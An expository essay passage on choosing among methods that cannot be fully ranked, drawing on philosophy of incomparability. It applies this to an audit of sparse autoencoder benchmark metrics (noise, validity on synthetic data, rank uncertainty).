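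A third group holds that the options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them is true. Chang replies with an example in which neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, each slightly worse in one respect than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so they are comparable. Chang finds it implausible that one small step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. She calls their relation "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. The philosopher Derek Parfit described such cases as roughly equal, meaning that the comparison itself is imprecise.

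Wlodek Rabinowicz's proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, comes closest to using a range of weights. On this view, two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If every weight from 0.5 to 0.7 is reasonable, a laboratory can reasonably prefer either A or B to the other, but it cannot reasonably prefer C to either.

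The dispute matters to a laboratory mainly because it affects what to do next. If A and B are unordered because nobody has measured how well each criterion predicts dangerous behaviour, an experiment could settle the question. If they are unordered because several exchange rates between faithfulness and researchers' time are reasonable, testing the methods again won't help, and the laboratory has to decide.

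### Making a decision without a full ranking

A laboratory can justify its choice of method even when a partial ranking leaves some methods unranked against each other. Sen proposed a standard he called maximization, which is to choose an option that is not worse than any other. With weights from 0.5 to 0.7, this permits A and B and rules out C. One objection to partial rankings is that a laboratory has to use some method, and "neither is better" doesn't tell it which. This assumes a stricter standard than Sen's, under which a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative.

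Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, makes a similar reply to Okasha, arguing that rationality only has to rule out some choices and doesn't require a complete ranking of theories. Arrow's theorem then poses no threat, because it concerns rules that must order every pair. This view also fits Kuhn's picture, since two rational scientists can choose different theories from those that remain.

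A partial ranking is more useful the more options it rules out. Dominance rules out nothing in the original table of circuit analysis, the probe and the SAE, so a laboratory that relied on dominance alone could choose any of them. Bradley suggests that further assumptions about which theories are possible would make the demands of rationality more informative. A laboratory can get more guidance by narrowing its range of weights or adding pass marks, as long as it has reasons for these choices.

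Chang would not accept Sen's standard for options that really are incomparable. She holds that a choice is justified only if some positive comparison supports it, though being on a par would count. This makes little practical difference to a laboratory that has compared A and B on both criteria. It knows how much it would gain and lose by switching, so its choice would be informed.

A more practical objection is that a series of permitted choices can leave someone worse off. Suppose the laboratory uses B and then switches to a slightly worse version of A, with scores of 0.88 and 0.28. This is permitted because neither method is ahead at every weight from 0.5 to 0.7. For the same reason, the laboratory can later switch to a slightly worse version of B, with scores of 0.58 and 0.68. Its method is now worse on both criteria than the one it started with.

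The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. The philosopher John Broome argues that someone who picks law over music has also rejected every worse career in music, so she should not take one up later unless she disowns her first choice. The laboratory could follow a similar rule and never adopt a method worse than one it has rejected. Another reply is that a career goes well only if the person sticks with it. Methods also benefit from persistence. Staff who have spent a year on circuit analysis will do it faster and better, so it will score higher for that laboratory than it did at first, which may settle the comparison.

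The philosopher Caspar Hare pointed out that partial rankings also raise a puzzle about uncertainty. Suppose a laboratory must buy equipment before it knows which of two equally likely kinds of model it will have to test. Plan 1 would provide a slightly improved A for the first kind and a slightly improved B for the second. Plan 2 would provide the ordinary B for the first kind and the ordinary A for the second. Plan 1 seems clearly better, because it offers the same two methods at the same odds, with an improvement to each. Yet whichever kind of model arrives, the method from plan 1 is not better than the method from plan 2.

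Hare argues for plan 1. If A and B score the same on both kinds of model, a range of weights supports his argument, because plan 1 has the higher average score at every weight in the range. The laboratory should therefore calculate each plan's average at each weight before comparing the plans, since it would miss this advantage if it compared the outcomes one at a time.

Funders have an easier decision, because they can support several methods at once. A funder that can't rank A against B could pay for both and drop C, which would also spread the risk in the way Kuhn described. A laboratory with money for only one method can choose between A and B on other grounds, such as which one its staff already know. It should say so when it announces the choice, or other laboratories may take it as evidence that the chosen method is better.

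## Noise and invalid criteria

The aggregation rules so far all treat the scores as accurate. If the scores are partly luck, one method can dominate another without being better. Suppose a laboratory enters one method twice under different names and tests each entry separately on three criteria, with random error in each score. One entry will beat the other on all three criteria a quarter of the time, and any sensible rule will then rank that entry higher. A criterion can also be invalid, meaning that it measures something other than what it is supposed to, and more careful testing then makes the wrong ranking more stable instead of correcting it.

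Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked SAEBench, which Chanin helped write, for both problems. The audit covers six metrics. Five come from the original suite: sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). The sixth, sae-probes, is a later version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin left out absorption, which diagnoses one specific fault, and unlearning, which needs chat models.

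SCR and TPP both involve deleting SAE features. For SCR, researchers train a probe to recognise a profession from data in which the probe can rely on gender instead, for example because every doctor is male. They delete the N features most associated with gender and measure how much of the lost accuracy the probe recovers on balanced data. For TPP, they train a probe for each of four professions and delete the N features that matter most to one of them. The score is the damage to that probe minus the average damage to the other three. N ranges from 2 to 500, and the usual setting in the audit is "top-10", meaning N is 10.

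### Running the same test again

Chanin ran each metric five times on a single SAE, changing only the random seed. Any difference between runs is therefore noise in the metric.

| Metric | Standard deviation | Mean score | Deviation as a share of the mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
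| Automated interpretability | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.009 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.008 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.022 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.021 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column is for someone who runs the metric once on each of two SAEs. A smaller gap than this is not significant at the 5% level. If s is the standard deviation, the threshold is

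2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

The √2 accounts for noise in both scores, and the 2.78 accounts for estimating s from only five runs. TPP is even noisier at top-10, where the standard deviation is 39% of the mean. The threshold there is about 0.039, above the average score of 0.025.

RAVEL's score is stable partly because it weights its two parts equally. One part measures whether a method makes the intended change, and the other measures whether it leaves other answers alone. Each has a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but they move in opposite directions from run to run and almost cancel out, so the combined score has a standard deviation of 0.001. If a laboratory gave the first part three times the weight of the second, that would rise to about 0.01.

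The percentages also depend on where a metric's zero is. In a smaller version of the tests, an SAE with random weights scored 0.744 on sparse probing, against 0.858 for a trained one, so most of the score requires no learning. Another way to judge a metric is to divide the gap between the trained and random SAEs' scores by the standard deviation of the trained SAE's score, which gives about 100 for RAVEL, 28 for sparse probing, 10 for automated interpretability, 8 for SCR top-10 and 1.5 for TPP top-10. By this measure, SCR looks almost as precise as automated interpretability and TPP still looks very poor, though the figures come from only three runs.

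### Telling SAEs apart

A metric can give the same result every time and still fail to separate good SAEs from bad ones. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs and tested 28 snapshots of each, assuming that scores on a good metric should improve during training. TPP scores fell during training for all four SAEs when N was 50 or more. SCR top-10 scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that training made those SAEs worse.

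The next test was harder and closer to what developers do. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each from three random seeds. For each of 34 scores, counting different settings of a metric separately, the variance has three parts: differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between snapshots of the same training run. The share that reflects the choice of variant is

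V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_snapshot).

In simulations with pure noise, the share of variance that the variant accounted for exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 0.20: sae-probes with one feature and with five, RAVEL, the fraction of features that are ever active, and three largely redundant measures of reconstruction accuracy. For sparse probing with one feature, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the seed for 71%.

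On nine of the 34 scores, including SCR top-10 and TPP top-10, a different variant came first for each seed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three seeds would produce three different winners 37.5% of the time if the winner were random. That would happen on about 13 of 34 pure-noise scores. Chanin treats the result as an illustration and relies on the variance shares.

Chanin also measured how well the metrics agreed, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. For the variants, the correlation between sparse probing with one feature and with ten was −0.4, although these are two settings of the same metric.

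### Errors that look like trade-offs

Noise alone can make criteria disagree, so an average correlation of 0.08 does not by itself show that SAE design involves hard trade-offs that a laboratory must settle by choosing weights. Suppose two criteria measure the same quality with independent errors, and real differences account for 20% of the variance in each. The correlation between their scores is then √(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.2, so the criteria look almost unrelated even though there is no trade-off between them.

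Noise can also cause a majority cycle. If three methods are equally good and three criteria rank them at random, the majority preferences form a cycle about 6% of the time. The laboratory might then look for a way around Arrow's theorem when it needs a larger test.

Some of the variation between seeds may be real, because SAEs trained from different seeds are different networks, and some may be better than others. A metric should respond to these differences when someone is choosing among twelve finished SAEs, but they should be averaged out when someone is choosing a design. But if most metrics were detecting real differences in overall quality, they should agree about SAEs trained from the same seed, and the figure of 0.08 comes from a single seed. RAVEL and automated interpretability might still disagree because they measure different qualities, but that explanation is less plausible for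 sparse probing with one feature and sparse probing with ten.

The choice of aggregation rule matters most when SAEs perform similarly, which is also when the scores are least reliable. The rule can then determine the winner, even though the differences between their scores may be mostly noise. When SAEs are very different, the metrics tend to agree, so many rules will give similar rankings.

### Checking scores against a known truth

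Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin tested validity on artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). This benchmark starts with 16,384 random directions dᵢ, which are the true features. For each sample, a program chooses which features are active, gives each a strength cᵢ, and adds them up:

a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b,

where b is a constant. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. An SAE sees only the sums a and has to recover the directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure its success in two ways. Direction match pairs SAE features with true ones and averages how closely they align. Activity match checks whether each SAE feature is active at the same times as the true feature it most resembles.

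Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 features, and built artificial versions of three metrics. These are their rank correlations with direction match, where the setting is the number of features used for probing or deleted:

| Metric | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
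| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP on concepts outside the SAEs' expected range (10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

SCR top-500 tends to rank better SAEs lower. SCR top-10 correlates fairly well with SAE quality, but it scored a perfect SAE, which Chanin built directly from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On three altered versions of the artificial data, its correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each version had only five trained SAEs.

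TPP top-10 is unrelated to direction match. Its correlations are better at higher settings, but better still in the last row, which is a control. The SAEs have room for only about a quarter of the true features and should mostly learn the most common ones, so a good metric should not depend on how they handle the rest. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to some mixing of features.

The audit doesn't establish why deleting features works so badly. One possible reason is that N is fixed in advance. A perfect SAE might represent gender with a single feature, so deleting another 499 would remove information that the profession probe needs. A worse SAE that spreads gender over many features would lose less of that information. This would explain why SCR gets worse as N grows, but it is a guess.

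SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs led in SAEBench, so removing both leaves a lead on three out of six. The design may still deserve its reputation, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best direction match and activity match, despite poor reconstruction. However, their data contain hierarchies, which Matryoshka SAEs are designed to learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data with 3,200 independent features, some far more common than others. Matryoshka SAEs recovered less than a tenth of these features, while TopK SAEs recovered 43%. Even when the true features are known, a ranking's reliability depends on whether the artificial data resemble a real language model.

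### The audit as a score table

Chanin names five properties of a good metric. It should track the truth, improve during training, have little noise, tell SAEs apart, and rank them the same way when someone changes a setting that shouldn't matter. If these are the criteria and the metrics are the methods, the audit is itself a score table:

| Metric | Noise | Correlation with direction match | Improves during training | Signal-to-noise ratio |
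|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.2% | 0.49 to 0.87 | Yes | 5 to 7 |
| Sparse probing | 0.3% to 1.2% | 0.49 to 0.87 | Yes | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| RAVEL | 0.2% | Not tested | Yes | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | Not tested | Yes | 1.8 |
| SCR | 3% to 7% | −0.64 to 0.65 | Often not | 1.5 to 3.9 |
| TPP | 3% to 39% | About 0 at top-10 | Not at top-50 or above | 1.1 to 3.9 |

The signal-to-noise ratio compares how much a metric varies across the four very different SAEs with how much it varies between snapshots of one SAE. The two probing metrics have the same correlation value because the artificial data had only one version of probing. The fifth property has no column because the audit does not include a comparable figure for every metric.

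Chanin calls sae-probes the most reliable metric tested. On these four columns it dominates sparse probing, SCR and TPP. It doesn't dominate RAVEL or automated interpretability, because their correlation with the ground truth is unknown. If RAVEL's correlation turned out to be 0.95, a laboratory would have to weigh its validity against the better signal-to-noise ratio of sae-probes. But no value in the empty cells could make RAVEL or automated interpretability dominate sae-probes. The result is a partial ranking in which sae-probes is above three metrics, unordered with two and below none. This is a good reason to use sae-probes by default, but it doesn't prove that sae-probes is the best metric.

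Dropping the column with the empty cells would give sae-probes a full win, but it would also ignore validity. Filling the cells with the average of the other metrics would assume that the untested metrics are typical. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) gives the cost of running a system as a common reason for missing scores, and more money could fill those gaps. The gaps here exist because automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, and the artificial data provide neither.

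Korznikov and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They trained SAEs with parts held at or near random values, and these scored about as well as normal SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test based on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). This is a reason to doubt both metrics, but the scores on sparse probing were also close (0.69 against 0.72), so the result doesn't settle how to rank the metrics. Some of these SAEs were also far from fully random. One kind kept each feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, where 1 means identical. The feature could still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start, while two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

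Another of Chanin's controls shows a weakness in sae-probes. It shuffled a working SAE's decoder directions among the features, so that the SAE could no longer rebuild the activations correctly. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, because both depend only on when features are active. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR top-10 fell from 0.208 to about zero. If the laboratory adds detecting a broken decoder as a criterion, sae-probes no longer dominates even SCR. This criterion matters if the laboratory wants to change a model's behaviour by editing features, but less if it only wants to detect concepts.

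The choice of criteria also affects how reconstruction error compares with the metrics in the table. Reconstruction error has a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 and improves steadily during training, but it may not measure what researchers most want to know, which is whether a design recovers the true features. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, three designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

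### Reporting a ranking with its uncertainty

When a metric has passed checks like these, resampling can show how much a ranking owes to luck. For several SAE designs and several criteria, a laboratory could follow these steps:

1. Draw datasets at random from those it used, allowing repeats, and use the same draw for every design.
2. Within each design, draw training seeds in the same way, and then evaluation runs for each trained SAE.
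3. Recalculate the scores, apply the aggregation rule and record each design's rank.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. Report how often each design comes first and the range that contains, say, 90% of its ranks.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) applies this approach to the average-rank rule. It redraws both tasks and prompts 1,000 times for a leaderboard of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers.

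The meaning of a result depends on what the laboratory resamples. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 language models on 57 subjects, with 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects, the ranks overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses. The first analysis applies only to those questions, while the second also gives some information about new subjects.

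Running the same tests more often is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of a model's score as

(σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N,

where N is the number of problems and R the number of runs on each. The term σ_b² reflects how much the model's chance of success differs between problems, and μ_w reflects how much its results vary between runs of one problem. Extra runs reduce only the second term. With 99 coding problems, unlimited runs would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by just 14%. After five runs per problem, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were still too close to separate. SCR and TPP use only two datasets each, so rerunning them can't show whether a ranking would hold on a third.

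Ordinary resampling gives unreliable rank intervals when methods are tied or nearly tied. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), these intervals contained the true rank about 98% of the time without ties but 66% with them. Neuhof and Benjamini instead test each pair of methods and correct for the number of tests. A method's best possible rank is one more than the number of methods reliably better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of methods minus the number reliably worse than it. If two of seven SAE designs are reliably better than a third and one is reliably worse, the third design's rank is between 3 and 6.

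Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, also use resampling but draw fewer tasks than the benchmark contains, which works better with ties. They applied this to 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. Two models tied for first place with 79.2%, but each came first in only about 30% of the resamples, and the third-place model came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues also estimate that the winner's curse made the leaders' score 0.9 points too high. The method that comes first among close competitors has usually had some good luck, so its score tends to fall when it is tested again.

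Xu and colleagues group models into tiers whose members all share at least one possible rank. The top tier contains thirteen models. A tier is easier to read than thirteen intervals, but it can hide real differences. Suppose three SAEs score 0.812, 0.806 and 0.801 on sae-probes, and only gaps above 0.008 are reliable. The first SAE is reliably better than the third, but neither is reliably different from the second. Their possible ranks are 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3. All three intervals include rank 2, so the SAEs would share a tier despite the reliable difference between the first and third. The laboratory should therefore publish the pairwise results as well.

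The right kind of interval also depends on what the reader wants to know. *csranks* (2024), a guide to software for such intervals, ranks countries by mathematics score and places the United Kingdom 13th, with a 95% interval from 7th to 23rd. That interval suits a reader who decided in advance to ask about the United Kingdom. A claim about every country's rank at once needs intervals that are jointly reliable, which are usually wider. Similarly, a laboratory that publishes a full ranking of methods needs stronger evidence than one that only wants to know where its own method ranks.

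With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically reliable. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether the difference exceeds a margin chosen beforehand, such as two percentage points of accuracy, rather than zero. A laboratory could set the margin at the smallest improvement that would make it switch methods.
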